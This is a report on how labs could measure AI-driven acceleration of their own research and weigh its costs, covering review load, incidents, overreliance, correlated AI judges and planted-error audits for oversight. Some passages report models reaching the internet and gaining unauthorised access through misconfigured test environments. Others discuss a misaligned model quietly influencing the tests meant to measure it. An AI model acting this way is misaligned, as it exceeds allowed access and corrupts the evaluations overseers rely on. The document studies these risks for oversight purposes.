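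Whether that is right depends on how one reads the second condition. If it requires only that the total pace double and that AI be a plausible main cause, a ratio between 1.9 and 2 with an 80% share meets it or nearly does. If AI alone has to double the pace, an 80% share would require a total ratio of 2.25, which is above METR's central figures. The answer also depends on the baseline. A pace of 29 points a year is almost double an earlier pace of 15, but only 45% more than a best earlier pace of 20.

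Before a company gets close to such a threshold, it should fix the index and the baseline, decide how to treat AI's share, and state how probable a doubling must be for it to act. If it acts only when the central estimate passes 2, it will be waiting until a doubling is more likely than not, which is late for a warning.

### What the public can check

Outsiders can check part of METR's finding by scoring Anthropic's released models on the public index to see the slope change. They can't check the unreleased models or the explanation of why the pace changed.

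Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but could describe the missing material only in general terms, such as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't examine its reasons because those details were redacted.

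Seeing the evidence might not settle the argument. METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. That is a good reason for more people to see it. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

That judgement has some safeguards. METR runs on donations, as Chan and Huamani report, and took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. But METR also notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives any evaluator in its position a reason to soften its criticism.

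Another weakness of voluntary access is that the company can cancel a check that might produce an awkward result. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on it, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result.

Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report and whatever else it knows. A subpoena could reveal the evidence once, but tracking a trend requires regular figures. OpenAI has called for mandatory public tracking of how AI is accelerating AI research. This would also stop companies from publishing figures only when the results look good.

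California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a limited start. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and at least one model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the developer reviews those risks before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it handles the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets.

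SB 53 does not require labs to measure how much AI speeds up their research. The law defines catastrophic risk by outcomes, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and faster research is not one of them. A lab that doubled its pace would have to report the change only if it was part of a risk assessment. Summaries of these assessments are exempt from California's public records law, so only the state receives them.

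A more useful rule would require labs to report the slope ratio, calculated on a fixed set of benchmarks and including unreleased models, along with the growth in staff, training compute and research compute over the same period. Labs could report each growth rate as a multiple of its earlier rate. If a lab reported that its research compute was growing 1.4 times as fast as before, competitors would learn little about how many chips it has or how it uses them, but outsiders could test whether AI or extra chips explains the acceleration. An independent evaluator could then check the underlying data, with the right to finish its planned checks.

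## Count the costs of internal use

Measures of a lab's overall progress reflect the hours its staff lose to checking and repairs, but not the money the lab spends on AI. They also can't show which cost to cut first, so an evaluator has to list the costs one by one. The last column of the table marks the costs that already lower measured researcher uplift, so that nobody subtracts them twice.

| Cost | How to record it | Does measured uplift already include it? |
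|---|---|---|
| Computing | Tokens and chip-hours for each project, including monitoring | No |
| Writing instructions | Session logs, including sessions that staff abandoned | Yes |
| Waiting | Gaps in session logs, minus time spent on other work | Yes |
| Reviewing | Reviewers' hours, and the share of changes nobody reviewed | Only if the study covers the reviewers |
| Rework | Hours spent repairing or redoing AI-assisted work | Only if the study lasts long enough |
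| Defects found later | Each fault, traced to the change that introduced it | Usually not |
| Incidents | Staff time, chip-hours and delays, plus a log of near misses | No |

### Computing

As an illustration, take a researcher who costs the lab $4,000 a working day and whose work without AI is worth exactly that much. AI use pays once it adds more value than it costs:

break-even gain = daily cost of AI / daily value of the work without AI

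At $600 a day, roughly what OpenAI's median researcher uses, the break-even gain is 15%. At $7,000 a day, roughly the 90th percentile, it is 175%, or an uplift of 2.75. Based on the coding data, uplift at Anthropic was probably about 1.5 to 2.5 in spring 2026. An uplift of 1.5 would be worth more than three times the $600 spent, but even 2.5 would not cover $7,000. The heaviest users may gain more than average, but a lab would have to check whether they do.

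These thresholds are probably too high, because a lab presumably hires people whose work is worth more than they cost. If the researcher's work is worth $8,000 a day, the thresholds halve to 7.5% and 87.5%.

AI spending can pay for itself overall and still include a lot of waste. Suppose the $4,000 researcher has an uplift of 2 with $600 of AI a day and 3 with $7,000. Spending $7,000 adds $8,000 of value, so it pays for itself. But the last $6,400 adds only $4,000, so the lab would do better to stop at $600.

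Both dollar figures use the prices that outside customers pay, which are higher than the lab's own cost. Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of the difference. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about 55 cents for each dollar of its $16.3 billion revenue. Third-quarter figures from Sacra, a research firm, imply about 58 cents. Sacra warns that this spending covers more than serving customers, so the cost of serving them is lower. If OpenAI's costs were 58% of its prices, the two break-even gains would fall to about 9% and 102%.

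The cost of internal use depends on both what the lab pays for its chips and what else it could have done with them. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed in advance to billions of dollars of cloud computing. If its staff stopped using Claude for a week, Anthropic would save little money but free a lot of chips. Internal use therefore costs almost nothing if those chips would otherwise sit idle, but close to the full price if Anthropic would otherwise sell the capacity to customers.

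The second case seems closer to the truth for late 2026. Sacra reports that Anthropic attributed a fall in its third-quarter margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing bought at higher cost, which a company with idle chips would not need. An evaluator should therefore calculate the break-even gain twice, at the lab's own cost and at customer prices. The lab can safely keep any use that breaks even at customer prices as well as at its own cost, but a use that breaks even only at the lab's own cost deserves a closer look, including a comparison with the experiments the same chips could have run.

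### Instructions and waiting

If a researcher's eight-hour day costs $4,000, 72 minutes of their time costs the same as $600 of AI use. Many people probably spend longer than that instructing agents, waiting for them and checking their work, so staff time may cost more than AI use for the median user.

Session logs record when someone sent an instruction and when the agent finished, but not what the person did in between. An hour-long run costs $500 of a researcher's time if they watch it, but little if they read a paper meanwhile. A lab can find out how much time people spend waiting by asking them at random moments what they are doing. Asking 20 researchers five times a day for ten working days would give 1,000 answers. If 12% were "waiting for an agent", the true share would probably be between 10% and 14%, though the range should be slightly wider because answers from the same person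 tend to be alike. At 12% of an eight-hour day, waiting would cost about $480 a day for each researcher.

The time people spend writing instructions is easy to undercount, because in the worst cases the agent never finishes the task. Someone may explain a task to an agent for half an hour, give up and do it by hand. The lab's records would then show that a person did the work, but not the half hour spent on the agent, unless someone had counted the abandoned session.

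### Twice as many changes to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of what happens to code review. It followed 802 developers at an ordinary software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Researchers compared how developers' output changed after they started using AI with how it changed over the same months for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. They attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to each developer's own AI use. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026, and the researchers can't tell how much of it AI caused.

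Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, but only to about $19, which would pay a reviewer earning $100 an hour for about 12 minutes' work. Computing was cheap at this company, where the scarce resource was people's attention. The balance may differ at a lab, since OpenAI's median researcher uses about 15 times as much computing, measured at customer prices.

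The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

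Unreviewed pull requests increased more than these percentages suggest, because the total number of pull requests tripled. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 for every earlier 100, and about 99 of them had no human review, a ninefold increase. An evaluator who recorded only reviewers' hours would miss this increase, because the company avoided much of the extra review work by accepting a greater risk of errors. The ledger should therefore also include the share of changes that were not reviewed.

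Review also became slower for the changes that people still reviewed. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging, after accounting for size, author and month. The company's overall delays peaked and then fell, but only because more changes bypassed careful human review.

Review is similarly thin in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen by about half since early 2024. Comments also fell on pull requests with no visible sign of AI, so carelessness with AI code is probably only part of the explanation. Reviewers may have had too much to read, or some of the code in those pull requests may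 also have come from AI.

Automated review doesn't always save people time, either. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot as a reviewer. Their maintainers then reviewed about 10% more pull requests and left 14% more comments on each, or roughly 25% more comments in total. Human-written changes were merged sooner, so a project could reasonably consider the extra work worthwhile. But a lab that expects automated review to reduce its reviewers' workload might see that workload grow instead.

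### What a revert rate misses

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. They reasonably treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is much weaker evidence that the extra changes were as good as the old ones, because developers undo a faulty change only if they notice its faults, and fewer people were looking for them.

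Developers can also fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old change. By April 2026, AI use had raised bug fixes per developer about 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether those fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones that AI had introduced. They found that developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after an AI-authored change than after another change. But these developers were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they may simply have been busier.

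The number of reverts can also grow while their share of all changes stays stable. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, and the harm to users depends on how many faults they meet rather than the fraction of changes that are faulty.

The revert rate is even less informative for research code than for product code. A product team keeps running its code, so faults tend to show up. A researcher may run an experiment once, record the result and never open the code again. If the code was wrong, nobody reverts it, and the lab keeps the wrong conclusion.

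To find such errors, the lab can have someone rebuild a random sample of experiments without looking at the original code. If the conclusion changed in 3 out of 60, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 14%. This takes a lot of work, but the lab can't get this error rate by counting code changes.

### Code that is harder to change later

Studies of maintainability have mixed results, partly because they measure different things. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites a finding that AI code has 63% more "code smells" (patterns that often make code hard to maintain), and evidence that development speeds up at first, then slows as warnings and complexity build up. But *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of this research, points out that most studies infer maintainability from features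 of the code instead of measuring the work needed to maintain it.

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) show how to trace problems in AI-authored code over time. They collected about 302,600 AI-authored commits from public projects and ran automatic code checkers on the files just before and just after each commit. They counted a problem as new if it appeared only afterwards, on a line the commit changed. They then checked whether each new problem was still in the latest version of the project.

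A study of AI-written commits found 484,366 new problems, and 22.7% of those that could be tracked were still in the code. In one case, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, and the program stayed broken for three weeks. But 89% of the problems were code smells, many of which may never cause trouble. The study also had no comparison with human commits, so it can't show that AI code is worse than what people would have written. A lab could use the same method on both AI and human code, and also record how many hours each repair took.

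Two studies measured later work directly, and their results are more reassuring. He and colleagues report that Borg's two-phase experiment found no maintainability penalty. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with agents. Each agent did the same task twice, starting once from code that human developers had changed and once from code it had changed itself in earlier tasks.

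Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own work than when they built on human code, mostly because their earlier work contained errors. Two-thirds of the projects they had changed were already failing tests from earlier tasks. When the inherited code passed all those tests and the next task had not already been done, the agents did about as well as with human code (2.7 points better, with an interval from 0.5 worse to 6.1 better).

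This suggests an easy remedy, which is to make agents pass every earlier test before anyone merges their changes. It will help less with research code, which often has few tests. Pan and colleagues also hid their tests from the agents, so agents that can run the tests should leave fewer failures than theirs did.

Although not everyone agreed, many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. If they are right, its new code no longer needs extra maintenance, but the company still has to maintain the worse code it merged in 2025.

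### Faults that AI catches

Internal use can also prevent incidents. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught a third of the bugs that caused past incidents. Anthropic describes the engineers who wrote that code as among the best in the world at building such systems, so skilled people had missed these bugs.

The finding is good evidence that automated review prevents some failures, but it measures only the benefit. A reviewer that objected to every change would catch every bug and still be useless. Suppose a lab merges 1,000 changes a day, the tool raises a false alarm on one in five, and each false alarm takes ten minutes to dismiss. At $500 an hour, the false alarms would cost about $4.2 million over 250 working days. If bugs caused $9 million of damage a year before the tool was introduced, preventing a third of it would save $3 million, which is less than the false alarms cost.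 With a false alarm on one change in fifty, that cost would fall to about $0.4 million, and the tool would save the lab about $2.6 million a year overall.

The test also used past bugs, from a time when people wrote more of the code. A Claude reviewer may do worse on code that Claude wrote because of shared blind spots. The lab can check this by planting known faults in human-written and Claude-written code and comparing how many the reviewer finds in each.

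### When an incident stops research

A single incident can seriously disrupt a lab's work. During OpenAI's July 2026 incident, the company shut down its training service on July 20, restored it later with much tighter restrictions, and paused some training for two weeks.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that meeting the new security standards "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but doesn't quantify either. In mid-August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The incident also diverted some of the chips that kept running, since most of the computing for experiments on Astra-class models went to testing safety and security improvements until August 6.

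Fortune (2026) reports that the incident also affected the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Their losses would not appear in OpenAI's accounts, so an evaluator who asks whether internal use is good for everyone has to add them.

It is less clear how much of the incident's cost to attribute to internal use. According to Fortune, the incident began in a controlled test environment, so it might also have happened at a lab whose researchers wrote all their own code. An evaluator could attribute to internal use only what the agents' access to internal systems added to the risk or the damage, and attribute the rest to developing capable models.

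Astra's computing fell by 59.2% in August for a separate reason: early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra had used about a quarter of the computing in question and that the total fell by only about 2%.

The loss of useful research was probably larger than 2%, because the work researchers moved to was presumably their second choice. If each redirected chip produced 70% as much value as before, the week's research would have lost about 6% of its value. That is still far less than a 59.2% fall suggests. A lab that can redirect its chips loses much less from restricting one model than from shutting down a service that all its models need.

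Like OpenAI, Anthropic lost time. Nolan (2026) reports that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July.

### Put rare losses into the sum

Most ways of measuring uplift would miss incidents like these. A survey or trial that lasts two months will probably fall in a period when nothing goes wrong. If something does go wrong, a shutdown stops everyone, including the people working without AI, so the comparison between the two groups would still favour AI even if AI had caused the shutdown.

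The evaluator therefore has to add the expected loss separately:

expected net benefit = yearly gain in an ordinary year − chance of an incident in a year × cost of an incident

Suppose a lab has 500 researchers who each cost $4,000 a day and work 250 days a year. If AI raises the value of each researcher's work by 25%, or $1,000 a day, and costs $600 a day per researcher, the lab gains $400 a day per researcher, or $50 million a year in total.

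Now suppose an incident stops half of them for ten days, which costs $12.5 million at their AI-assisted output. It also wastes $37.5 million of computing and delays a new model, losing $150 million in sales. The total is $200 million, or four years of gains. All these numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the chance of an incident:

| Chance of an incident in a year | Expected loss | Expected net benefit |
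|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 million | $40 million |
| 10% | $20 million | $30 million |
| 25% | $50 million | Zero |
| 50% | $100 million | −$50 million |

If the chance of a loss is 10% a year, the lab would see the full $50 million gain and no sign of the risk in nine years out of ten, and a $150 million loss in the tenth.

Nobody knows how likely a serious incident is at any lab. One incident in one year of heavy agent use is consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from once in forty years to more than five a year. Near misses are more common, so they give a better early estimate. If a lab logs 40 near misses a year and judges that one in 200 would have become a serious incident with slightly worse luck, it should expect about one serious incident every five years. The one-in-200 figure is a judgement, but staff can revise it as cases accumulate, and a rise in near misses is itself a warning.

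The same calculation can show whether a precaution is worth its price. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the model use it monitors, though the figure varies widely between workloads. In the example, that would add $120 a day for each researcher, or $15 million a year in total. The monitoring would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $200 million incident by more than 7.5 percentage points, say from 15% to 7%. If the chance was only 5% to begin with, the monitoring could not save the lab as much as it cost, but it might still be worth having to protect outsiders whom an incident would harm.

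## Test whether safety staff rely on AI too much

How often incidents happen depends partly on safety staff, who also use AI models to write tests for dangerous abilities, grade the answers, search logs for misbehaviour and analyse results. An unnoticed error in this work can do much more harm than one in product code. Faults in product code tend to show up when people use the product, but a faulty test for a dangerous ability can make a dangerous model look safe, and nobody outside the team will notice.

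Suppose a test asks an agent to break into a practice computer, but a fault in the test prevents the agent from connecting. All 50 attempts fail, just as they would if the model couldn't hack. The lab may then release the model or give it more access, and not discover that it can hack until someone uses that ability.

Errors that make a safe model look dangerous are easier to catch, because people recheck alarming results. The errors they miss are therefore likely to be ones that make a dangerous model look safe. When Anthropic surveyed staff about Opus 4.6, for example, it followed up only on the answers that implied more risk.

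A safety failure can stay hidden for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one at Anthropic. According to the security blogger's commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company didn't notice the failure for eleven months and then had to revise an earlier risk rating. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logs that would have revealed the problem. Nothing suggests that AI caused this mistake, but an error introduced by AI could stay hidden in the same way.

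Other errors have obvious effects. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which a misconfigured test environment let Claude models reach the internet and gain unauthorised access to real computer systems. The misconfiguration might have gone unnoticed if it had only lowered the models' scores.

### Accepting AI output unchecked

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People may follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Both conditions are probably common at an AI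 lab, where checking an analysis can mean running it again and many people think highly of the models they build.

AI help can make people more accurate overall without making them better at catching the AI's mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, and the smaller gain could easily be chance. When the model was wrong, people adopted a wrong AI answer more than half the time.

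Average accuracy would hide this problem. Suppose a model is right on 90% of items, and its help raises people's accuracy on those items from 70% to 87% but leaves it at 70% on the items the model gets wrong. Their overall accuracy rises from 70% to about 85%, but they still miss 30% of the items the model gets wrong. Evaluators should therefore report results for those items separately.

The kind of help also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for a typical person. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the human checkers.

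Accuracy was 89.3% with the human votes for those 280 sentences and the AI's ratings for the rest. It rose to 91.3% when the people could also see search results and quotations the AI had collected. But they relied too much on the AI when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict.

As people improved with practice, the search results and quotations, which had been the better kind of help, no longer made them more accurate, and help that steered them towards an answer made them less accurate. A lab should therefore keep testing its review tools after it introduces them. But Jain and colleagues recruited members of the public rather than safety researchers, who may be harder to mislead on subjects they know well.

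Labelling work as AI-assisted may not make reviewers more careful. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), developers reviewed four pieces of code that contained zero, two, two and four planted bugs. Researchers randomly varied whether the page described the author as junior or senior, and whether it said the author had used AI. The author's seniority biased the reviewers' ratings, but the AI label did not. Reviewers at a lab, where almost everyone uses AI, might ignore such a label too.

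### Losing the skill to check

Some Anthropic staff worry that they are losing the skills they need to supervise Claude. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised trial by the company, gives some support to a related concern, that people learn less about a new tool when AI helps them use it. The 52 developers in the trial had all used the programming language Python for more than a year, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once.

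Half the participants could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. They then took a 14-question, 27-point quiz without AI on the concepts they had just used.

The group with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.010, 95% interval roughly 1 to 7 points). Anthropic gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The largest difference was on debugging questions, which test the skill most relevant to finding faults in AI-written code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

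Results also varied with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
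| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The last row is the most worrying for safety work because the people in it used AI to find faults and then did worst on the quiz. But the groups are tiny and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who understood least may have asked for the most help.

The trial measured how well people learned a new skill, not whether they lost an old one, and it tested them only minutes later. It used a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning even more because people don't have to think about what to ask at each step.

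Evidence over longer periods is mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI-assisted practice were associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those linked to teams for two elite contests. Among newer users who reached one of those contests, those who shifted more towards this kind of practice tended to perform better without AI.

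This may mean that very skilled people use AI in ways that help them learn. But it could also be a selection effect, since people who let AI replace their practice may never have qualified. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people with AI scored lower at every level of experience, so a lab shouldn't assume that its senior staff are unaffected.

Twice a year, a lab could give safety staff a broken evaluation to debug without AI and compare the results with their earlier ones. The lab would have to enforce the ban on AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of participants used AI when they had been told not to, so the researchers switched to a platform where they could record people's screens.

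### When the judge makes the same mistakes

A lab can save its staff's attention by having one model check another. This works only if the second model doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. A measure called error consistency shows how much two models' mistakes overlap:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. Suppose each model is right on 90% of items. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items. The second model would be right on 90% of the items the first got wrong, so it could catch those mistakes.

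Now suppose they agree on 94% of items, so that k is 0.12/0.18, or 0.67. Both are then wrong on the same 7% of items, and the second model shares 70% of the first model's mistakes. If the second model can catch only mistakes it wouldn't make itself, it catches 30% of the first model's mistakes instead of 90%, even though it is just as accurate as before.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure to account for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is. The researchers then had nine models grade other models' answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy.

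For example, a judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%, so a lab that relied on this judge would have picked the worse model.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, AI judges will become less independent as labs rely on them more. But the evidence is correlational, and the study measured similarity using multiple-choice tests. Models might share fewer mistakes on long research tasks, or might find it easier to check an answer than to produce one.

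Later work found similar patterns. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, especially models from the same provider or family. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge. The two kinds made correlated errors, even when the researchers used more capable versions. Some of this correlation may reflect disagreement among the people who supplied the "correct" grades.

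A judge from another company is therefore probably better than one from the same model family, but a lab shouldn't treat it as fully independent. The lab should measure how much each pair of models' mistakes overlap, using items with known answers. Human judges are valuable because they share fewer of the models' mistakes. In Jain and colleagues' study, human accuracy fell much less than the AI's on sentences where the AI was unsure.

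### Models that work on their own tests

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Anthropic used the model extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it, and that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

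Anthropic judged that this did not create a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because models trained with its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular if Claude helped to repair the tests that looked for those goals, and Anthropic doesn't specify which tests Claude worked on.

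An honest mistake could also distort the results. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high with experimental supporting software as with the standard version, so a careless repair to such software might halve a score. A misaligned model could exploit any of these forms of trust to hide its own faults.

A lab can guard against some of this by running each repaired test on an older model with a known score. If that model's score falls from 60% to 45%, the repair has changed the test. The lab can also run the test on a version of the new model without safety training, which Anthropic already produces for its evaluations. If that version seems to refuse dangerous requests as often as the finished model, the test is probably broken.

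### Track the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. AI can increase the need by producing more work, making more errors or raising the stakes of each decision. It can also reduce oversight, for example if a lab employs fewer researchers or its researchers stop following what their agents do.

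Nobody can measure the gap directly, because there is no agreed unit of oversight. Chan and colleagues instead propose 14 metrics related to AI research, of which four are particularly useful here:

| Metric | What the lab records | Feasibility | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects by level of review | Defects in a random sample of AI output, how serious they are, when someone found them and who had reviewed the work | Low to moderate | People disagree about what counts as a defect, and existing checks may miss more AI errors than human ones |
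| Time spent on oversight | Share of researchers' time spent reviewing AI output and debugging AI behaviour | Moderate | Time doesn't measure attention or quality, and tracking software raises privacy concerns |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | What AI contributed to decisions such as launching a training run or releasing a model, and how people checked it | Low to moderate | Answers are subjective, and staff may understate AI's role to protect their reputation |
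| Permission lists | Which actions AI may take, and what approval each one needs | Moderate to high | Exceptions may be common, and approval may be a formality |

The first metric comes closest to measuring the gap, but it takes the most work and is easy to misread. Reviewers who look harder find more defects, and managers may send them the riskiest work. A lab might therefore know of defects in 4% of carefully reviewed analyses and 1% of lightly reviewed ones, even if careful review helps. To make a fair comparison, the lab should assign the level of review at random and have someone else search both groups for remaining defects in the same way.

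To interpret the time staff spend on oversight, a lab also needs to know how much work there is to check. If a team reviews AI output for ten hours a week while the number of analyses rises from 20 to 80, the average time for each falls from 30 minutes to 7.5. That could be fine if better tools have made review four times as fast, but otherwise the team is probably skimming.

The survey on high-stakes decisions should be short enough to include in a lab's existing approval forms, as Chan and colleagues suggest. It could ask whether AI proposed the options, analysed the evidence or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. If staff increasingly adopt AI recommendations unchanged while the defect rate rises, that is a serious warning sign. But a rise in either measure alone could have an innocent explanation, such as AI making better recommendations.

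### Plant errors and see who finds them

All these metrics depend on defects or habits that someone notices. An audit with planted errors avoids this problem because the evaluator knows where the errors are. Here is one way a lab could run it:

1. Choose a type of work, such as analyses of dangerous-capability tests, and decide which errors would matter to a safety decision.
2. Put known errors into copies of real analyses, and mix them with copies that contain no known errors. Staff should know that audits happen, but not when or where.
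3. Have staff review these copies in their normal way. Record what they catch, how long they take and how often they object to work that is correct.
4. Randomly choose some reviewed analyses that contain no planted errors. Have people redo them from the original data without AI and without seeing the first answer.
5. Give some of the same work to independent reviewers from another team, who don't know what the first reviewers concluded.
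6. Remove every planted error before the work can affect a decision, using a list kept by someone outside the team.

The planted errors should resemble real ones. The evaluator could give the agent the wrong version of a model, make a grader pass blank answers, or leave out failed runs. The last error is similar to one in Epoch AI's study, where the models reported their best runs without properly disclosing the others. Errors from past incidents are even better, because at least one team missed them.

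If staff find 30 of 40 planted errors, their catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 86%. That is precise enough to show a serious weakness, but not to detect a small change from one quarter to the next.

To measure whether staff rely on AI too much, the evaluator should randomly give some reviewers an AI verdict that wrongly approves the analysis, and give others no verdict. The comparison is needed because staff might miss just as many errors without AI, so a low catch rate alone doesn't show overreliance. If reviewers catch 55% of planted errors with the wrong verdict and 75% without it, the verdict lowered the catch rate by 20 percentage points. A lab would need about 90 reviews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

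The evaluator should also show reviewers a typical mix of right and wrong AI verdicts. If reviewers see only wrong verdicts, they will soon learn to ignore them, and will look more careful in the audit than they are in normal work.

Planted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones, so the true catch rate may be lower than the measured one. Redoing a random sample by hand avoids this problem, but getting a precise answer takes far more work, as it does with rebuilding experiments.

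Comparing two reviewers' findings gives another estimate of the total number of errors. Suppose one reviewer finds 8 real errors and another finds 9, with 6 found by both. If they search independently, the estimated total is 8 × 9 / 6 = 12. Together they have found 11, so about one remains.

This method fails if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose two similar models review the work, and the second finds the same 8 errors as the first and one more. The estimated total is 8 × 9 / 8 = 9, so the lab would conclude that the reviewers had found every error, even if three remained. At least one reviewer should therefore be a person who works without seeing the model's comments.

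### Count what escapes

The lab can combine the volume of work with the catch rate to estimate how many errors get through:

escaped errors = volume × error rate × share missed

The error rate is the share of analyses that contain an error before review. The formula assumes one error per faulty analysis. Suppose 3% of analyses contain an error, and AI lets a safety team produce four times as many:

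| | Analyses | Errors before review | Share missed | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 3 | 20% | 0.6 |
| With AI | 400 | 12 | 25% | 3 |

Escaped errors rise fivefold, although reviewers are only slightly less thorough and the AI makes no more errors per analysis than people did. The chance that at least one error escapes rises from about 45% to 95%. To keep escaped errors at 0.6 with 400 analyses, the team would have to cut the share of errors it misses from 25% to 5%, or keep missing 25% and cut the error rate to 0.6%.

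The result is only as accurate as the estimated catch rate. The interval from 40 planted errors puts the share missed between 14% and 40%, so the number of escaped errors could be about 1.7 to 4.8.

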